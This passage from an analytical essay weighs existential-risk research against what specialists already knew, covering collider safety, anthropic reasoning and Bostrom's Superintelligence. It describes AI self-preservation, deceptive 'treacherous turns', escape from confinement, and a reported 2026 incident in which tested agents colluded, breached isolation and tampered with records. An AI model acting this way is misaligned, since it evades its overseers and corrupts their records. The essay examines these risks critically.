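Economists already knew nearly all of this, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay. This is called the winner's curse, and economists knew that rational bidders lower their bids to allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues noticed that people with a shared, unselfish aim can make the same mistake. An auction theorist on the panel would probably have recognised the problem as soon as somebody described it.

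It is less clear that following Bostrom and colleagues' advice to conform would make the world better. They concede that the advice does poorly against the historical record, since mavericks and whistleblowers started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, discusses this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset the discouragement. A scientist today would need to know whether the curse or the pressure to conform is stronger in their own field. The curse also weakens when agents share their errors. If all 20 countries rely on the same mistaken climate model, they will tend to make the same decision, and the chance that at least one acts will be closer to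 the 16% for a single country than to the 97% for 20 countries with independent errors.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom also proposed slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it, which he called differential technological development. The aim is to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and this does not require anyone to stop a technology for good. Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively ceases. Even if he is right, the order still matters, because a defence helps more if it arrives before the threat.

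Suppose that a quantum computer able to break today's encryption is 15 years away and that replacing the encryption will take 20 years. Secrets would be exposed for five years. Extra funding that brings the replacement forward by six years would close the gap without a ban on quantum computers. Developing a substitute for a harmful technology can also work. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so people who buy early make panels cheaper for those who buy later. After ten doublings, the price is about 11% of what it was.

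People practised differential technological development long before Bostrom named it. Sandberg traces it to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught threatened cities how to defend themselves to make aggressive war impractical. Technology scholars also had a large literature on responsible research and innovation, which the Technology Liberation Front's *Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible* (2017) describes as an effort to build values into technologies before their release. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, argues that work on responsible innovation had mostly shaped one technology at a time, and recommends looking at how technologies affect each other's risks. They believed their article was the first in academia to set out the principle comprehensively. Macrostrategy researchers added to an old practice a general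 principle that may help funders choose among many technologies.

Someone still has to judge which technologies reduce risk. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no reason to suppress Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a technology has direct effects, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is general-purpose, but he thinks the priority is clear because methods of making powerful AI safe must be developed before the AI itself. Judging whether a piece of research will mainly improve safety or mainly make AI more powerful requires machine learning specialists.

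### Whether the search still finds anything

Nobody has a rule for telling when a deliberation ladder has ended. In principle, the search should stop when the likely gain from more research no longer justifies the effort, but judging that requires knowing how likely another reversal is. Bostrom instead advised his audience to avoid irreversible actions and to change their plans by less than a new argument seems to require. He also suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. Chess players do something similar when they count pieces because they cannot calculate to the end of the game. *Against Maxipok*, an essay published by Forethought, disputes this rule.

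Bostrom gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everybody time. He thought the secretary might have made the world worse, because the list's main effect could be to make AI arrive sooner. If macrostrategy researchers cannot tell whether a mailing list does good, officials have reason to be cautious about their advice on AI policy.

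Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defended the search in a 2019 article on strategy research, their term for research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They argued that people who want to reduce existential risk don't yet know which actions help and which do harm. Someone who approaches the wrong officials, or the right ones badly, could make governments take the subject less seriously. They thought research was less likely to do direct harm, since there is more time to correct its mistakes before anyone acts on them. They expected the value of such research to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while researchers work out what to ask, speeds up as each answer leads to new questions, and slows again when the remaining questions are too hard. They thought existential risk strategy was still immature and deserved more money, and they were also making the case for Convergence,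 their own new organisation.

A reader commented that researchers had "almost exhausted" the crucial considerations they could reliably find in this way, though many more probably existed, and invited them to disprove this by producing valuable results within the next few years. Both sides could accept the S-shaped curve and still disagree about where the field stood on it. Rozendal and colleagues also conceded that the value of a strategy research project is hard to judge even after it is finished, because its consequences are difficult to trace.

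80,000 Hours cites ideas that later became established topics. It credits Bostrom and Carl Shulman with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and notes that the AI company Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda. It says the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were the first to emphasise the interests of all future generations when comparing global problems. It also traces the field of wild animal welfare to researchers such as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

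These claims give the field too much credit for originality. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked in 1964 whether robots could be conscious and have rights. Utilitarians had long refused to discount the welfare of future people, as Bostrom noted in 2003. Ng published his work on wild animals in 1995, ten years before FHI existed. Macrostrategy researchers did help get people working on some neglected questions. That is evidence of influence, but a company can put AI welfare on its agenda without anyone knowing whether AI systems have welfare.

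All of these ideas predate the 2019 challenge, so none of them answers it. 80,000 Hours mentions newer research on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over their roles. Forethought has studied how AI could help a small group stage a coup, and says on a fundraising page that its research has informed AI companies' plans. If these dangers are real, researchers had not finished the search by 2019. But political scientists have studied coups for decades, and they would be well placed to judge how much easier AI would make one if machine learning researchers told them what AI systems could do.

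## Collider disasters and other events without precedent

Unlike political scientists, who have many past coups to study, physicists have no past case of an experiment that destroyed the Earth. Around 2000, some people began to fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to start at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, would be the first. RHIC smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The same fears returned a few years later over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva.

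The critics worried about three possible disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would turn every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter. Or it might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

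Physicists replied that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, many of them at much higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying either. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, against vacuum decay, but it has a gap when applied to strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving fast and may do no harm, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave debris moving slowly enough to react with ordinary matter. The physicist Arnon Dar and two colleagues therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. Dar and his colleagues used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that RHIC's risk was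 below two in a billion for each year it ran.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought that other physicists had misread their own figures. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he quotes Dar's group as saying that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But at the group's limit of two in a billion a year, RHIC would more likely than not destroy the Earth in that time. Even over RHIC's planned ten years, that limit allowed for 120 expected deaths (the probability of disaster multiplied by the six billion people then alive). Four other physicists, whose report helped persuade the US government to authorise RHIC, first described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such comments after Kent objected, and said that their theoretical arguments alone were convincing.

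All these figures are upper limits, as Kent stressed, and the true risk could be zero. But he calculated that a limit consistent with official policy on radiation would have to be about one in 10¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when you drop that assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

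P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The first term is about one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

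The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a study of biomedical journals, that between one and ten papers in every thousand would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Some errors never lead to a retraction. Authors may make a mistake in a calculation, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. They may choose a bad model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The underlying theory may also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

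Dar's argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the two in a billion the argument was meant to establish.

The weak point in this method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw leaves you with whatever estimate you would have made without the argument, which may still be low. Someone who then puts the chance of strangelets destroying the planet at one in a million gets a total risk of about two in a billion, double the report's figure. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what P(X|not A) should be for the LHC, so they calculated how low it would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw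 must be below 0.15%. They thought CERN needed an argument for a figure that low, and that an interdisciplinary group should look for one.

A good reply, which Ord and colleagues largely accept, is that physicists can supply several arguments that would all have to fail before a disaster could happen. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this for black holes in 2008. They argued that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it were stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a type that would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of failing would all fail only one time in a million. These three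 aren't fully independent, since they all rely on present-day physics, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and you should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the 10% chance that it was right would raise your estimate to about one in ten million.

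The formula is an elementary rule of probability, and physicists had noticed the problem it describes. Kent wrote in 2003, two years before FHI opened, that the collider limits meant little unless someone could say how confident to be in their assumptions. The particle physicist Lisa Randall made a similar remark about low-risk predictions in general. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which quotes her, discusses the problem as it applies to courts. It also reports that Mangano, speaking at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number, because even a one in a billion chance of a mistake would account for nearly all the risk.

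So a panel that included Kent and a statistician would have reached most of this without FHI. Ord and his co-authors turned a complaint about two reports into a method that anyone can apply to other reports, and they collected error rates to use in it. This was useful, but it required no knowledge that the specialists lacked. However, the RHIC episode suggests that the specialists who run an experiment may be poor judges of its safety, and Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess the risk.

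### What survivors can infer

The cosmic-ray argument relies on the Earth's survival. But if the Earth had been destroyed long ago, no one would be here to observe it. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that evidence is available only if someone exists to collect it. A standard comparison is a fishing net with six-inch holes. If you catch only fish longer than six inches, you have learned nothing about how many smaller fish are in the pond.

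In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the physicists had overlooked this effect. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had so far escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that this effect could not distort. For black holes and strangelets, they pointed to the survival of other planets and very old stars, whose destruction need not have killed us. That doesn't work for vacuum decay, because we would see the decay only at the moment it reached us.

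Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often vacuum decay could occur. No more planets can form in a region that has decayed, so if decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and calculated how often observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as ours. If the average wait for decay were under 1.1 billion years, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. This gave an upper limit of roughly one catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven physicists thought that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as RHIC to trigger a disaster, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

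Kent replied within weeks in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005). He pointed out that an asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. A planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is therefore the same whenever it formed, and the Earth's late formation cannot be used to estimate how common such disasters are. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes, and uses the formation date only against vacuum decay, which could also prevent a planet from forming. Kent also objected that the Brookhaven physicists' factor of 1,000 shrank to 10 on the most cautious assumptions, and that nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being true was small compared with one in a trillion. *Probing the Improbable* used the same reasoning three years later.

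Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to supervolcanoes, asteroids and other natural hazards. Imagine 2,000 planets like ours, each with a one in two chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given million years, and suppose life survives only one eruption in ten. A thousand planets have no eruption, and life continues on all of them. The other thousand have an eruption, and life survives on 100. Only 100 of the 1,100 planets with survivors, or one in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past, although the true rate was one in two. The survivors seem to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor is larger for deadlier events, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events nobody could survive, the historical record should give us no confidence at all. They called the part of history that survivors cannot observe the anthropic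 shadow.

This conclusion spread widely among people who work on existential risk. Ord repeated it in 2020 in the book that contains his estimates for each risk. In June 2022, the Effective Altruism Forum user tobycrisford challenged it in a post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He defended the ordinary historical estimate but admitted that he was probably missing something, because so many clever people believed in the shadow.

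The philosopher Teruji Thomas, at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made the most thorough criticism in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that Ćirković and colleagues overlooked that survival is itself evidence against frequent, deadly eruptions, since life seldom lasts long enough under those conditions for anyone to look at the record.

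The two effects cancel. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, life survives one eruption in ten, and the true rate is either one in two per period or one in 11. Among planets with survivors, such a record is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. But life is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods at the lower rate. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 70 to 1. You get the same answer if you ignore survival and treat the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses, because one eruption leaves survivors a tenth of the time whatever the rate.

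Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no volcanoes. The Martian would have existed whatever happened here, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she would take the Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same facts should agree with her. The fishing net is a misleading comparison because the size of its holes doesn't depend on the fish, whereas our existence depends heavily on how dangerous the Earth is.

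Thomas's argument rests on one contested assumption, that you should match your beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. People who accept the doomsday argument reject this, as Thomas expects. But their view implausibly implies that the probability of heads in an ordinary coin toss can depend on how many people would live after heads and how many after tails.

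If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees were entitled to cite the Earth's survival all along. Ord and colleagues had presented the neglect of selection effects as a proven flaw in the RHIC safety case that physicists had missed for five years. On Thomas's analysis, the existential risk researchers made the mistake, in papers that had passed review at *Nature* and *Risk Analysis*. A panel of specialists would probably not have come up with the anthropic shadow, but if the idea is false, it still fails the pooled-panel test.

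### How long humanity has lasted

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to set an upper limit on the rate of natural extinction. This is the best-supported result in this line of work. The survival record reflects all natural hazards, including any that nobody has thought of, which a sum of known hazards would miss.

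"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, as palaeontologists often do for other species. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the rate had been one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Counting from an earlier date lowers the upper limit on the rate.

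| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that would make survival a one in a million chance | Yearly risk that would make survival a one in ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

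Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested whether selection effects would spoil the result. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case anyone able to date fossils would find a long history behind them. In the simplest of their four models, this development happens by chance at a steady rate, and accounting for it changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The change is small because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would find only a short past.

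The limits fail only if science takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks they did not need to correct for selection, but his method gives the same limits as their uncorrected one, so the result holds on either view.

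It also agrees with other evidence. The typical extinction rate for a mammal species is at most about 1.8 per million years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. One estimate puts supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest limit and more frequent than the others. But people in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

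A palaeontologist and a statistician could have done the central calculation in an afternoon, because all the data were in print and the astrophysicist Richard Gott had already, in 1993, used humanity's past survival to estimate its future. On the pooled-panel test, the result is borrowed knowledge, though the specialists had not assembled it themselves. The limits cover extinction but not the collapse of civilisation, and they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues excluded nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. They still concluded, mainly from a rough calculation about nuclear war, that human activity is probably a greater danger than natural hazards. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, the risk in 1962 was at least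 one in 3,000, more than four times the loosest natural limit. The one in 1,000 is an illustration and cannot be checked against the historical record.

### Carrying the methods over to AI

The formula for flawed arguments applies to any claim that an AI system is very safe. Suppose a developer argues that a new system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and you think there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. Your estimate should then be about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the developer's. Most physicists would still expect no collider disaster if one safety argument failed, but people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is without a good safety argument. The formula can't settle that disagreement because it takes this probability as an input.

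The method makes little difference to the estimates now common for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public debate, observes that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Allowing for a small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10%. Very high estimates fall for the same reason that very low ones rise. If someone argues that the probability of catastrophe is 99%, and you think there is a 20% chance that the argument fails and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does, your estimate should be about 81%.

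The AI case has no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays or the fossil record. Collisions like those in a collider have happened many times in nature, but no natural process has produced a machine more capable than people. The history of AI is also too short to substitute for a long natural record. By the looser standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used, ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 21% a year, and even that assumes that the systems of the next ten years will be no more dangerous than those of the last ten.

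## Superintelligence and the AI researchers who rejected it

Bostrom had no past AI catastrophes to count, so he argued for the danger by working out what a very capable machine would do. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the field's best example of seeing a problem before most of the relevant specialists did. Sandberg reports that it began in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk and grew into its own book. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a January 2011 conference whose speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new AI company.

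Some of the ideas were much older. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that machines might one day take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not really intend, and a few years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Bostrom joined these ideas into a single argument.

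### The argument of the book

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. His argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. High intelligence therefore would not guarantee that a machine was kind, and a machine that was brilliant at science and strategy could want only to make as many paperclips as possible.

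Bostrom then argued that some subgoals help with almost any final goal, an idea he called instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its present goal, becomes smarter and acquires money, energy and raw materials. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even without any fear of death, because it could not make paperclips while off.

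Such a machine might also become powerful very quickly. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the machine does most of the improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If that effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If improvement also becomes easier, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom thought an explosive rise was more likely than one that gave society decades to adapt. In an explosive rise, the leading project might become too powerful for anyone else to stop.

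That leaves the problem of control. Developers can limit what a machine is able to do or shape its goals. A confined machine might find a flaw in its confinement or persuade someone to let it out. A machine with badly specified goals might follow them too literally. A machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into grins. Testing may not reveal harmful goals, because a machine that has them has a reason to behave well while it is weak and people can still correct it. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the machine stops pretending.

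### Philosophical objections

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. A brilliant surgeon could be a murderer, but we can't infer from that how many surgeons are murderers. Developers train AI systems to behave in particular ways, and the thesis is not evidence of how likely this training is to produce harmful goals. Bostrom needed it only to rebut the assumption that intelligence brings kindness. His case that harm is likely depends on the other steps of his argument.

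Another objection is that a superintelligent machine would think about its goals as well as its methods, and would see that covering the Earth with paperclips is pointless. The usual reply is that the machine would judge its goal by the values it already has, and by those values the paperclips matter. The objection succeeds only if there are moral truths that any intelligent being would both discover and act on, and people often know what is right and don't do it. However, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, and a machine that never questions its goal seems to lack it. A defender of the reply can drop wisdom from the definition, since a machine could outdo people at engineering, hacking and strategy without it.

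Instrumental convergence assumes a machine with goals that reach beyond its immediate task. A program that translates a letter has no use for more energy or money once the translation is done. Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, developed this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that an economy could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from many specialised AI services, with little need for a single agent that has goals of its own. Bostrom had already argued that modest goals may not be enough to stop a machine from seeking resources, because one told to make exactly one million paperclips might go on recounting them forever, using more and more resources to become slightly surer of the total. Companies also have a reason to build agents that can run long projects, because those agents save the most labour.

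Some critics expect progress in AI itself to solve the control problem, so they think slowing AI down would also delay the solution. This is plausible for methods that researchers can develop only by experimenting on advanced systems, but such progress doesn't help if a dangerous system arrives before the method for controlling it.

### What AI researchers said at the time

Many AI researchers objected more simply that it was too early to worry. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Fortune (2016) reported. He did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes earlier remarks in which he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he did not know how to work productively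 on something so far away. He later told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that there was "no clear path" to sentient AI, though Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to be sentient.

Ng was claiming both that the danger was distant and that early work on it would be wasted. The computer scientist Michael Littman made the second claim more sharply in 2015, comparing proposals for specific safety mechanisms to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote Littman in a catalogue of sceptical arguments, also quote a reply to Ng that a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there, since companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI.

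In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published survey evidence against Bostrom in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers had sent an anonymous survey that March to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long records of major contributions. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni took this to mean that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon and that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity.

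The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, so their answers gave little reason to ignore it. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near. He had also asked about the danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

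Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data. Dafoe was not neutral, since he was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, as the institute noted when it publicised his and Russell's reply. But he and Russell were right that the survey could not show whether superintelligence would be dangerous. AI researchers may be the best judges of when it will arrive and still have no special expertise on what it would do.

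### How far to trust the surveys

FHI's researchers were among the first to survey AI experts systematically, beginning in 2011. Sandberg thinks such surveys may be more useful as evidence of what AI researchers believe and value than as forecasts. In a survey led by Katja Grace in 2017, researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw a real chance of extremely bad outcomes, including extinction. Follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023 found shorter timelines. Bostrom wrote that the median answers in his own survey put too little probability on later dates for human-level AI.

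The surveys also suggest that AI researchers as a group had not missed the danger. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists prominent researchers who took it seriously, including David McAllester, who thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. Ng and Etzioni were well known, but they did not speak for everyone in AI. Few of their worried colleagues, however, worked on the danger full time.

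In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, about two thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

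| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
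| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that may escape control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and he suggests that explaining such ideas better would make safety arguments more persuasive.

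Field's sample supports only weak conclusions. He emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered, and people with strong views on AI safety were probably more likely to do so. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a Cambridge AI safety fellowship to which Field belonged. The link between knowledge and worry could also run the other way. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to learn the terms, just as people who believe in horoscopes are more likely to study astrology. Field's own figures also suggest that vocabulary matters less than he thinks, because many respondents evidently accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what the idea predicts, and academics agreed almost as strongly as safety researchers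 did.

### The book against the events of 2026

By late 2026 some of the world's leading AI researchers were publicly taking seriously one part of Bostrom's argument, the intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) appeared that September. Headlines credited it to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of today's methods, but he is the fifth of 22 authors. The others include Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

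The paper isn't wholly independent of existential risk studies. The lead author, Alan Chan, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, and Tom Davidson works at Forethought. The authors trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and Turing and do not cite Bostrom's book. According to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), Hinton wrote in October that the idea was old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to think an intelligence explosion could happen soon. Recent results seem to have persuaded these researchers more than Bostrom's reasoning did.

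Developers' own reports now document the start of the self-improvement process that Bostrom described. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026. Between March and August, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic used its own models for those ratings, so they need outside checking.

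Chan and colleagues then consider what would happen if AI did all of this work. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. They also use a more precise version of Bostrom's fraction, in which λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Past data from three areas of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which means each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, progress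 would slow, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the last.

The data don't settle which case is real. For two of the three areas, plausible values of λ/β extend well below 1. The calculation also leaves out a possible shortage of computing power. If experiments need ever more computing power as AI models grow, software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody knows which research tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but they do not claim that one is likely by a given date.

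**Instrumental goals and control.** In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents set up a shared message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Nobody had told them to seek access or hide what they had done. The incident resembles what Bostrom predicted and counts against the view that developers can easily confine such systems, but it doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI also discovered what had happened and moved to contain the agents, which it could not have done with the machine in Bostrom's worst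 case.

Bostrom did not foresee that the leading AI systems would learn mostly from human writing. Much of *Superintelligence* is about how a programmer could express a value such as happiness in code. Present systems usually understand what a person means by "make people happy", and developers adjust their behaviour by training them on examples. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand such requests too, but he worried that it would do so only after its goals were fixed, and wouldn't care. Language models understand ordinary requests while they are still weak enough to retrain, which makes the problem easier than he expected. They still sometimes disobey instructions they understand, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, so the problem remains. Littman's airbag comparison seems fair when applied to the book's detailed proposals for specifying goals, which suited a different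 kind of machine.

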